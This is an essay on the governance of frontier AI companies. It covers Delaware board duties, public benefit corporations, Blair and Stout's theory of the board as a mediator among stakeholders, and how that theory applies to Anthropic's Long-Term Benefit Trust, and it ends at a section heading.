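# Boards as mediators among stakeholders in the governance of frontier AI companies

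## Boards, duties and the legal forms of AI companies

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have an unusual legal structure. Both have a public mission in their founding documents and investors who expect a return, but the investors do not choose most of the directors at either company. People who study these companies disagree about what such a board is for and whether it can serve that purpose.

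One theory in corporate law holds that a board exists to settle conflicts among everyone who contributes to a company, including employees and business partners as well as shareholders, and that no single group should control the board. Supporters think such a board suits a company that has promised to benefit the public. Some critics expect financial interests to prevail over any board. Others fear that the directors would answer to nobody, and others would rather give a separate safety body the power to stop a release. The debate draws mainly on the company law of Delaware, whose statute governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company.

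### What a board does and who chooses it

Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do, unless the charter (the founding document that a company files with the state) assigns the task differently. Officers such as the chief executive run the company day to day. The board hires and dismisses them and sets long-term strategy, but it needs shareholders' consent for some major transactions. It decides by majority vote at a meeting where enough directors are present. It can delegate almost all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, but the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a matter on which the statute gives shareholders a vote.

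Shareholders normally elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them with or without cause. But a charter can divide the shares into classes and give one class the right to elect one or more directors, in which case only that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's arrangement relies on this rule, which does not tie the right to the size of the class's financial stake. A charter can therefore give control of a board to a holder with a very small claim on profits.

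Most young technology companies use the same freedom for the opposite purpose. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual pattern in a start-up funded by venture capital. The investors buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack, and insist on board seats to reduce their risk. Together they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can then replace senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and steer the company towards a sale.

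Directors owe fiduciary duties regardless of who elects them. These are legal duties to act with care and loyalty towards the company and those it is run for. *The Delaware Way*, an official account of the law by the State of Delaware, explains both duties. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's best interests. Directors may not push through an unfair deal in which they have a stake, take unreasonable steps to keep their board seats, or break the law because it is profitable. They must also make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has systems for complying with the rules that apply to it. Care means learning the relevant facts before making a decision and critically reviewing the information management supplies.

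Courts enforce these duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted with due care and in good faith. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, which means departing drastically from what one would expect of a careful director. The justification is that shareholders themselves would not want directors to avoid sensible risks for fear of a lawsuit. A charter may also free directors from personal liability for damages when they breach the duty of care, but not when they breach the duty of loyalty. If most of the board has a conflict, the rule may not protect the decision, and the directors will generally have to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation.

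Delaware judges examine how directors decide much more closely than what they decide. Suppose a board delays a new AI model for three months of extra testing. If the directors have read the evidence and have nothing personal to gain, a shareholder who thinks the delay foolish has very little basis for a lawsuit, even in an ordinary company. The directors would have the same protection if they reviewed the same evidence and released the model immediately.

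### For whose benefit

American lawyers usually trace the debate over how directors should use their wide discretion to an exchange in 1931 and 1932. Adolf Berle, a New York lawyer and scholar, argued that the managers of large companies hold their powers in trust for the shareholders alone. He worried that shareholders had become too scattered to keep watch and that managers could quietly divert profits to themselves. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, shared the worry about self-dealing but rejected Berle's conclusion. Dodd argued that the law permits and encourages business mainly because business serves the community. Railways and utilities already had to give adequate service at reasonable rates, and the public was coming to believe that industry owed its workers some economic security. Dodd thought regulation alone would not be enough, since managers could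 still seek the highest profit within tighter limits. Dodd hoped instead that managers would come to think of themselves as professionals with duties to the public. Shareholders were unlikely to develop the same sense of duty, since many had never seen the property that paid their dividends.

Berle replied within the year and accepted Dodd's case as economics and social theory, a concession people tend to forget. His objection was that nobody had a way to hold managers to duties towards workers or the public. If the duty to shareholders were weakened before such a mechanism existed, Berle argued, managers would have absolute power and would use it to serve their own claims. Later writers made Berle and Dodd the founders of opposing schools, which oversimplifies what both of them wrote.

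Shareholder primacy, whose supporters count Berle as one of their own, is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may still consider other groups insofar as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, as Glover and Korn (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*. In practice this is a loose constraint, because directors can present almost anything they do for other groups as a long-term investment. It is tighter when control of the company is up for sale, because directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for the shareholders, under a doctrine named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics maker Revlon.

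Stakeholder governance is the view that directors should also weigh the interests of employees, customers, partners and society, for their own sake and not only when doing so is profitable. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, endorsed a version of it in 2019. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts a related argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argue that governments cannot regulate away every harm that companies do to outsiders, and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than scrubbing the air afterwards. They conclude that companies should pursue what their shareholders want, which may include clean air, and not just the market value of the shares. This remedy still depends on shareholders, so it goes only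 part of the way to stakeholder governance. Full stakeholder governance has to answer Berle's objection and name someone who can hold the directors to account.

### The public benefit corporation

An ordinary corporation leaves a board to settle these questions within the limits above. Delaware created an alternative in 2013, the public benefit corporation or PBC. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, and it can raise capital and pay dividends like any other. The difference lies in the charter, which must name at least one specific public benefit, and in the directors' duties. Under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must run the company in a manner that balances three things:

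- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit that the charter names.

The statute does not rank the three interests that directors must balance, or set a minimum for any of them. When directors make a decision that involves this balance, they meet their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no separate duty to the members of the public whose interests they weigh, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the benefit, using objectives and standards chosen by the board. It does not have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

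Courts said almost nothing about this for thirteen years, until the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. The dispute concerned MPower, a public benefit corporation (PBC) that lends to international students and was running out of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, who also owned about a quarter of the shares, offered new money in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would have given the lenders about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had objected in writing and demanded a vote, which never took place.

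The court dismissed the shareholders' suit. According to Glover and Korn, it held that the Revlon duty to maximise value for shareholders does not bind the directors of a PBC, because pursuing price alone contradicts the duty to balance. It also found that the statute protected the directors. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not allege gross negligence. The requirement of sound judgment also does little to help plaintiffs, since the court read it as ruling out only deals in which the company gets nothing in return.

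The ruling is early and rests on weak pleadings. The plaintiffs had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing, an appeal could change the law, and the court left open whether it should examine the reasonableness of the balancing more closely when control of a company changes. The plaintiffs also argued that the directors had done no balancing, but the court would not consider this argument because they raised it late and without specifics, so the case did not establish whether the committee had thought about the students.

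A PBC board, then, has little to fear from its shareholders whether it puts the public or the share price first. Some scholars go further and call the form nearly redundant. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, they reason that the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who take other groups into account. *Drakes Landing* suggests that this overstates the case, because the form matters in a sale of control, where an ordinary board has the least discretion.

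### Nonprofit control and purpose trusts

The PBC form permits a board to favour the mission but does not require it to, so much depends on who picks the directors. Two arrangements take that choice away from investors. Each creates a mission guardian, a person or body outside investors' control with the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

One legal structure is a nonprofit that controls a business. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. It can still hold the controlling rights in a company that has shareholders, even without owning most of it. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company but holds about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* valued that stake at roughly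 $130 billion.

Firms controlled by foundations are more common in Europe than in the United States, which has had very few since the 1970s. The research surveyed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found them fairly profitable, and scholars think they have a better chance of resisting short-term pressure. It is less clear how closely the foundation should be involved in the business. Some distance between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help keep profit from overriding other goals. But these firms also appear to flourish when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners, which is hard to do from a distance. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to American companies with the capital needs of AI developers.

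The other device is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the settlor gives property to trustees, who manage it for particular beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has a declared purpose in place of beneficiaries. Most American states now allow such trusts, but because there are no beneficiaries to enforce the terms, the settlor must appoint someone who can, or a court will. A company can issue a special class of shares with the right to elect directors and place those shares in a purpose trust. The trustees then elect directors as a shareholder would, guided by the trust's purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way.

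### Which company has which form

The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the profit motive would keep the risks of advanced AI in check, and they expected a board partly insulated from shareholders to make safer decisions. A pure nonprofit would have provided more insulation, but it cannot sell shares to raise the large amount of capital needed to build frontier models.

Other large developers have made different choices. The table gives the position in late 2026.

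| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, with a purpose trust that holds special shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; other shareholders elect the rest |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a controlling nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes directors |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation; formerly a Nevada PBC | Elon Musk, with about 82% of SpaceX's votes at its flotation |
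| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Shareholders |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders |

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a "quiet convergence" of the leading AI developers on the public benefit corporation (PBC). Only two companies on this list are PBCs. xAI, Musk's AI business, registered as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the business in February 2026. The voting figure comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation that June. According to the prospectus, Musk also elects a majority of the board through shares that carry ten votes each. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported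 Musk's plan to rename the AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, as SpaceXSI.

Delaware has also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Until 2020, its statute required a supermajority of shareholders to approve the conversion of a PBC into a conventional corporation. Now the board and an ordinary majority of the votes can end the balancing duty, unless the company's charter requires a larger one.

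## The theory of the board as a mediator

Berle and Dodd argued about whom directors should serve. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout instead ask why people who depend on each other's work would hand control of it to a board. They describe a public company as a team whose members have each put in something they cannot easily take back. The team includes shareholders, executives, ordinary employees and sometimes creditors or a local community. Its members will disagree over how to divide the proceeds, so they need someone whom none of them controls to settle their disputes.

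Most corporate scholars of the time worked with a principal-agent model, in which shareholders own the company and hire directors as their agents, and the main task of corporate law is to keep those agents faithful. Blair and Stout accepted that directors can be lazy or disloyal. But they doubted that this problem explains why public companies exist, because investors who mainly fear unfaithful managers could choose a partnership or a private company and keep much tighter control. They reasoned that investors in public companies must get some benefit from giving up that control.

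### Dividing what a team makes

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz defined team production as production that uses several types of resources, belonging to more than one person, to make a product that is not simply the sum of what each resource would have produced separately. Their example was two movers loading a truck. Blair and Stout prefer the example of a group of researchers developing a drug. One identifies the active ingredient, another designs the production method, a third works out how to purify the compound, and a fourth tests for side effects. If the drug succeeds, nobody can say how much of the profit each researcher earned, because all of them were needed to make it.

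If the researchers agree in advance on how to divide the profit, each will be tempted to shirk, since the shares stay the same however hard anyone works. If they wait until the profit arrives to divide it, each has a reason to spend time and money fighting for a larger share, which economists call rent-seeking.

Some simple numbers show how much is at stake. Suppose three people work on a joint project. Each chooses a level of effort e, at a personal cost of e²/2, so that extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. Output is the sum of the three efforts, and nobody can observe anything except the total. (Adding up efforts understates what a real team achieves, but it keeps the arithmetic easy and leaves the incentives intact.)

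| Arrangement | Effort by each | Output | Cost of effort | Cost of fighting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no dispute | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Equal thirds, fixed in advance | 1/3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Full effort, split left open | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

An effort of 1 from each member is best for the team, because beyond that point the burden of extra work outweighs what it produces. With fixed thirds, a member who works harder bears all of the extra burden but receives a third of the extra output, so each member stops at 1/3. Larger teams realise less of the possible gain. With equal shares, ten members would each stop at 1/10 and realise 19% of it, compared with 56% for three.

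The last row assumes that each member spends 0.5 on the fight, which uses up everything the team gained by working hard. A milder dispute would leave some of that gain, but the open split beats fixed thirds only if each member spends less than about 0.22 on the fight.

### Three earlier solutions

Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person should monitor the others, pay them a fixed wage and keep whatever is left. The monitor then has an incentive to catch shirkers, and the others have no surplus to fight over. This works if the monitor can see who is shirking and the workers are interchangeable, so it suits manual work such as loading freight better than research.

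In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams whose monitor cannot see how hard each member works. He proved that no contract can pay out exactly what the team produces and also give every member the right incentive to work. One solution is to penalize the whole team when output falls short. In the example, the three would receive 1 each if output reached 3 and nothing if it fell short, so nobody would want to slacken. An outsider would keep the output if it fell short.

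But the outsider now profits from failure. If one member cuts their effort from 1 to 0.9, the outsider collects 2.9 and can pay that member 1 for doing so. After subtracting the cost of effort, the member gets about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for honest work. Whoever absorbs the undistributed money must therefore be unable to influence the result.

The rest of the theory depends on an assumption that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales added in a 1998 paper, that members must make firm-specific investments. These are investments of effort, skill or money that lose most of their value if their owner leaves the company. An employee who spends years learning one firm's systems has made such an investment. A shareholder's money can be used anywhere at first, but it becomes firm-specific once the company has spent it on wages and specialised equipment.

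Someone who makes a firm-specific investment risks losing the return on it to the firm's owner. Suppose two researchers, A and B, must each spend years on a project that is worthless to anyone else, and A owns the project. Once B has done the work, A can pay B just enough to stay and keep the rest of the project's value. B expects this, and so invests less from the start.

The usual advice in economics was to give ownership to the person whose investment matters most. Rajan and Zingales showed that ownership can fail to motivate even the owner, who may profit more from threatening to sell the project to a third person than from putting in the work. They suggested giving control to someone outside the team. The outsider would choose who takes part and receive a small share of the output, enough to give them a reason to choose a productive team.

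### Handing control to a board

Rajan and Zingales thought their outsider resembled the passive shareholder of a large company. Blair and Stout found this odd, since such shareholders do not hire or dismiss anybody and do receive most of what is left over. They cast the board in the role. They also had a candidate for the party that absorbs undistributed money: the company itself, which as a legal person can own property and has no wishes of its own. (It can act only through people, of course, so the danger of a bribe moves to the directors.)

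In this theory, people who form a public company give up control over its assets and output. Managers settle disputes among the people below them, and the board settles the rest. Blair and Stout call this structure a mediating hierarchy, and other writers call the board at the top a mediating board. A member of the hierarchy who dislikes a ruling can leave, but loses the value of any firm-specific investment. The board can also expel members of the hierarchy.

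Members accept the board's authority because others would hold back without it. They can lose a lot of control as a result, particularly if they are founders. Steve Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had removed him from day-to-day management. Workers may also want a boss for their own benefit. Blair and Stout cite the economist Steven Cheung's account of labourers in China before communism who hauled boats upriver in teams and jointly hired someone to whip any of them who slackened.

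In the numerical example, a board that kept all three members at full effort and prevented the fight would secure the full gain of 1.5, minus whatever the directors wasted. Blair and Stout argue that a careless board could waste half the gains or more and still be worth having, if the alternative discouraged nearly all investment. In the example, however, a board that wasted more than 44% of the gain would leave the team worse off than a fixed split into thirds would.

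This calculation assumes that the board keeps everyone at full effort, but the theory does not prove that it can. Directors can measure individual contributions no better than Holmström's monitor could. Blair and Stout rely instead on deterrence. An executive who knows the board could dismiss her is less likely to award herself an enormous salary while profits fall, so the board rarely has to act.

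A board also does not end the fight over how gains are divided, since members can lobby the directors. Blair and Stout expect them to, and say that political power will partly determine what each group receives. They do not promise a fair division. An essential member needs only a modest premium over the best alternative elsewhere to stay.

The other gap in the theory is why directors would be fair if nobody controls them. The 1999 article gives several reasons. Directors want to keep their seats, which they would lose if the team fell apart, and they want a reputation that brings other appointments. The duty of loyalty stops them from taking the gains for themselves. Social norms also matter, and *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board* (Blair and Stout, 2001) gives these more weight. It cites social science research on people who behave in a trustworthy way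 even when they would suffer no obvious punishment for doing otherwise. Such behaviour, it adds, depends heavily on social signals, so whether directors are fair depends greatly on who they are and what others expect of them.

### The evidence from corporate law

Blair and Stout claim that a mediating board is a good arrangement and that American law already provides one for public companies. They support the second claim with a set of rules that look strange if directors are the shareholders' agents.

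Directors, unlike agents, do not have to obey instructions. Even a unanimous shareholder resolution to pay a dividend does not bind the board. In the 1954 New York case *Auer v. Dressel*, the court held that directors could ignore a shareholder resolution demanding the return of a dismissed officer.

When directors breach their duties to the company, a shareholder may sue on its behalf, but the damages go to the company, where they also protect creditors and employees. Blair and Stout infer that shareholders have this right because shareholders are usually well placed to defend the team. They also note that creditors may bring such claims once a company is insolvent.

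Courts have also let boards favour other groups at the shareholders' expense. Under the business judgment rule, judges have upheld gifts to charity and decisions to forgo profits to avoid harming a neighbourhood. In 1989 a Delaware court allowed Time's directors to reject a high offer from Paramount in favour of a merger that they thought would preserve the company's culture of journalistic integrity. A few years earlier, in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, the Delaware Supreme Court had said a board facing a hostile bid could consider its effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community.

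The common explanation for board decisions that favor other stakeholders over shareholders is that they serve shareholders in the long run. Blair and Stout reply that this makes little sense for the people who hold the shares on the day of a takeover offer. If the market price is the best estimate of what the shares will earn under current management, a higher offer is better for them. The explanation does make sense for shareholders as a class over the life of the company. Moving a factory abroad may enrich today's shareholders, but workers who had expected the move would have asked for higher pay or learned fewer skills specific to the firm. Investors can therefore gain by giving up the power to exploit their workers.

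Blair and Stout suggest that the *Revlon* rule on sales of control, which looks like an exception to the theory, marks where the theory stops applying. A company passing to a single owner no longer has a board that could mediate.

### The board as an internal court

Blair and Stout's 1999 article limited the theory mainly to public companies with dispersed shareholders. Blair's 2015 article, *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, extended it to private companies and described in more detail how a board settles disputes.

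The law gives the board authority over many of the decisions most likely to divide a company, including the choice and pay of the chief executive, dividends, new shares, mergers and dissolution. The business judgment rule protects most of these decisions from review by courts, so the board has close to the final say. Few people want to bring it a dispute when they cannot predict how it will decide, so most will settle among themselves.

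Blair draws on a model by the legal scholar Brian Broughman to explain why the parties also ask for less. Suppose a start-up's founders want to spend $10 million on a risky product, while its investors want to spend nothing. Neither side has a majority on the board, and an independent director with the deciding vote favors about $4 million. The director will pick whichever proposal is closer to that figure, so a side that makes an extreme demand risks losing to the other. The founders do better to ask for $5 million and the investors to offer $3 million, which narrows the dispute before anyone votes.

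Many start-ups have boards of this kind. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies and found that in about 61% of cases neither the founders nor the investors held a majority of seats. Outsiders acceptable to both held 23% of the seats on average. Broughman found that independent directors held the deciding vote in 64% of the financing rounds at 54 Silicon Valley companies. Founders and investors thus often choose a tie-breaker when they are free to bargain, but these figures do not show how the tie-breakers voted or that employees had any say in choosing them.

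The board of Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England, had tie-breaking directors who favored one side. Two branches of the Demoulas family each had two seats. All the shareholders elected three more directors, who were supposed to be neutral, by majority vote. For years a shareholder with 5.5% of the votes sided with the branch of the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, so that branch chose all three.

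In 2013 she changed sides. Within a year the company had made a special payout of $300 million to family shareholders, and the board had dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas. Thousands of employees and customers, who had no votes, responded with protests and a boycott that by some estimates cost $10 million a day. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire stepped in. In August 2014 the two branches agreed that Arthur T.'s side would buy out the other, and he returned to his job.

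Blair suggests that the governors may have helped simply because they belonged to neither camp, but she is guessing, since she did not know what they had said to the family. The earlier events are better evidence. The directors in the supposedly neutral seats sided with whoever could appoint them, and the employees forced a settlement by stopping work, which the board had evidently not foreseen.

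Statistical evidence is harder to interpret. According to Blair, hundreds of studies have looked for links between the make-up of boards and company performance. The only consistent finding is that independent directors, especially on audit committees, are associated with less accounting misconduct. Blair argues that good mediation would not show up in such data, because members settle the easy disputes themselves and the board decides only close calls. Blair may be right, but the studies would produce the same result if boards made no difference, so they cannot support the theory.

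### Objections and replies

In an ordinary company only the shareholders elect directors. This is a difficulty for the theory, which holds that no member controls the board. David Millon, in *New Game Plan or Business as Usual?* (2000), and Alan Meese, in *The Team Production Theory of Corporate Law: A Critical Assessment* (2002), both doubted that the law fits the theory as well as Blair and Stout claimed.

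Blair and Stout anticipated the objection and replied that in a large public company the vote hardly amounts to control. Most shareholders own too little to bother with the details, and the existing board usually picks the candidates. They argued that somebody has to choose the directors, and shareholders at least want roughly the same thing. An election in which creditors, executives and workers all backed their own candidates would bring back the fighting that the board exists to prevent. Shareholders also have few other ways to make themselves heard, while employees and lenders deal with the company directly and can bargain over their contracts.

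The claim that votes mean little has become less plausible. Blair and Stout themselves noted in 1999 that pension funds and investment companies had acquired large blocks of shares, that unions had declined, and that boards had begun to pay more attention to the share price. They read this as a shift in bargaining power among the members, which their theory allows. But if one member's power keeps growing, the board eventually stops being a mediator. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita have since argued that directors have little incentive to use their discretion to benefit anyone but shareholders.

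Bratton (2021) concludes in *Team Production Revisited* that the theory still describes corporate law well, even after two decades in which shareholders gained a great deal of power. His sympathetic article appeared in a symposium honouring Blair's work, but he admits that the theory never won general acceptance. He attributes this more to scholars' values than to the theory's accuracy. Most corporate scholars worry above all that managers are unaccountable, and they were reluctant to adopt a theory mainly concerned with encouraging investment. Bratton considers the choice between these concerns a judgment call, and thinks opinion could change as powerful shareholders create an accountability problem of their own.

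Other critics accept that employees and others make firm-specific investments but deny that these people need a mediator. Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued that they can protect themselves adequately by contract, which leaves the board free to serve shareholders. Holmström's proof suggests a reply. Contracts work for things the parties can specify and measure, such as a wage or a loan repayment, but they work poorly for a researcher's contribution to a discovery that nobody can yet describe.

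Stephen Bainbridge offered the main rival theory in *Director Primacy* (2003). He agreed with Blair and Stout that directors, not shareholders, hold the power in a public company. He reasoned that a large group of people with different interests and information cannot run a business by consensus, so it works better to let one body decide. But in his view, the directors must use their power to increase the shareholders' wealth and have no duty to divide the gains impartially.

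Much of the legal evidence fits both theories equally well. For example, a rule that directors may ignore a shareholder resolution establishes that the board decides, but not whose interests it should serve. The theories conflict when a board knowingly sacrifices shareholders' interests for someone else's, and on this point the Delaware courts have moved towards Bainbridge's view. Blair reviews several decisions that trouble her. In 2007 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a company close to insolvency must still manage it for the benefit of its shareholders. In 2010 the Court of Chancery told the founders of craigslist, who ran their website largely as a community service, that a for-profit company with outside investors could not pursue purely philanthropic ends. In 2013, in a case about the sale of a software company called Trados, the same court said that directors should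 aim to maximise long-term value for the holders of ordinary shares.

All three cases concerned conventional corporations, and the last two involved private companies in which a minority complained of unfair treatment. The cases still weaken the claim that Delaware law already requires every board to mediate. The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) removes part of the difficulty, but it cannot make the directors impartial.

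### When the theory applies

The argument for a mediating board depends on facts about the company, and a company can have an independent board without meeting these conditions.

In Blair and Stout's theory, members of the corporate team must have made firm-specific investments that contracts cannot protect. Where workers are easy to replace and can change employers without loss, wages and ordinary contracts are enough, as in Alchian and Demsetz's model. Blair and Stout allow that creditors or a town may qualify as members if they have committed something to the company. Whether people who only bear the risks of the company's products count as members is a separate question.

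A board can mediate among stakeholders only if none of them controls it. A majority shareholder would have that control, as would a chief executive who picked the directors. Moving the power to appoint directors from shareholders to someone else does not guarantee neutrality, since the new appointer may also favor one side. It helps if both parties to a likely dispute have approved the person with the deciding vote.

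The members must also stay and accept the board's rulings. They will usually do so if leaving would hurt them more than losing the argument. A member who can take the most valuable assets elsewhere, or halt the business, can reopen any decision, as the employees of Market Basket did. The board then has much less power than its legal authority suggests.

Finally, the board can hold the team together only while the company produces a surplus, because it must give each essential member somewhat more than that member could get elsewhere. In a company near insolvency, shareholders may prefer a gamble that could save their investment, while creditors want to sell the assets and recover their loans. The directors can still choose between the two groups, but they no longer have enough to make staying worthwhile for both.

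## The case for a mediating board, and Anthropic's version of it

Developing a frontier AI model resembles the drug project in Blair and Stout's example. Some researchers assemble the data, others design the model, others keep a huge number of chips running together for months, and others test the result for dangerous abilities. Investors and suppliers commit money long before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. If the model sells well, nobody can say how much of the revenue each contributor earned.

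Applying the theory to AI companies in this way is an inference from Blair and Stout's conditions. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped Anthropic design its structure as outside lawyers, and their description of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* does not mention team production. Neither does Anthropic's own 2023 account, which gives a different reason for the design. The theory can still help predict where such a structure will hold and where it will fail.

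### What the contributors stand to lose

Suppliers of chips and computing have a lot at stake. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, used the final prospectus for Anthropic's flotation to estimate the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers have to build much of that capacity in advance. If Anthropic, one of their largest customers, failed, they could rent a finished data centre to somebody else, but probably at a lower price. Some suppliers also have financial ties to Anthropic. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on the day the flotation closed.

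Investors' money is harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $94 billion. In Blair and Stout's account, this money becomes firm-specific only when the company spends it, and Anthropic has spent slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion before the flotation and still had $131 billion of it. That will change quickly, since about $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. A shareholder can sell on the stock exchange, but only to a buyer who takes over the same risk.

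The researchers fit the theory least well. Rival developers compete hard to hire them, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company. A researcher's general skills are worth as much at her next employer, but by leaving she loses her place in a team that has learned to work together and the value of knowing one company's code and unpublished methods. If she took the job because of the company's promises about safety, she also loses her influence over whether it keeps them.

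Founders have put in years of work, and surprisingly little of their return comes as ownership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before it went public, according to a source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each of the seven founders who share voting control has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their main interest is in the company's direction, and they would lose their influence over it if somebody else took control.

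### Why none of them should be in charge

Each of these contributors has reason to fear control by the others. Google, for instance, sells computing power to Anthropic, owned 13.4% of its shares after the flotation, and trains competing models. If Google chose Anthropic's directors, they could steer orders towards Google's chips or hold back a product that threatened Google's own. Other suppliers would see the danger and commit less.

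If investors controlled the board, researchers who joined for the safety work would worry that the board could drop it once they had built the model. Founders with complete control could likewise spend investors' money on research with no prospect of a return. If researchers ran the company, they would have to settle their own disputes over pay and computing time.

Contracts can settle some of these disputes. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Decisions about a new model are much harder to cover in a contract, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it.

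Suppose a finished model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. Investors want the income from a release, suppliers want their chips in use, the sales staff have promised the model to customers, and some of the researchers want several more months of tests. A board that belonged to none of these groups could order the tests and decide who should bear the cost. For example, it might cut spending on other projects and keep paying suppliers. Each group would sometimes lose, but if all of them expected a reasonably fair hearing, they would have less reason to hold back their work or money at the start.

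The legal form helps because the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) need not accept the highest price in a sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, whose directors could not have refused it merely because they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

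This is the strongest form of the case, but it is stronger for some contributors than for others. Macey's argument that contributors don't need a mediator seems to fit suppliers with good lawyers and detailed contracts. A researcher with three job offers can also protect herself by leaving. Mediation therefore adds most in disputes over new models, and how much it adds depends on how easily researchers can change jobs.

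### The trust as its lawyers designed it

Among the large AI developers, Anthropic matches the theory most closely, but its reasoning was different. When it explained the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can often negotiate terms that reflect the full costs and benefits of dealing with a company, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic expected AI's effects on such third parties, which economists call externalities, to be unprecedentedly large.

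Blair and Stout want an independent board because contributors cannot fully protect themselves by contract, whereas Anthropic assumed that many contributors can and worried about everyone else. Both arguments support a board that investors do not control, but they could later lead to different conclusions if the contributors all agreed on something that was bad for the public.

Anthropic was already a PBC, so its directors were allowed to consider the public. But only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them, so they had little incentive to do so. Anthropic responded by giving the trust special shares, which according to Morley and colleagues carried very small financial rights. The trustees were to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that they would elect this majority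 within four years. It phased in the power partly so that it could correct mistakes, and partly because it thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

The trust's purpose mirrors the company's own, so the trustees must see that Anthropic honours the balancing duty of a PBC. They may not ignore investors, and in this respect their instructions resemble a mediator's, but they do not mediate disputes themselves. Anthropic expected them to concentrate on long-range matters rather than intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. One such matter was whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

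Several provisions keep the trustees connected to the company, according to Morley and colleagues. Trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request the information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees decide each year whether to keep them. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

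The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes an obvious source of bias. Rajan and Zingales instead proposed an outsider with a small stake in the team's success. Without such a stake, Anthropic's trustees have to care about the company for other reasons, such as their reputations or a belief in the mission. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described relying on five such people as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

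### Five classes of share

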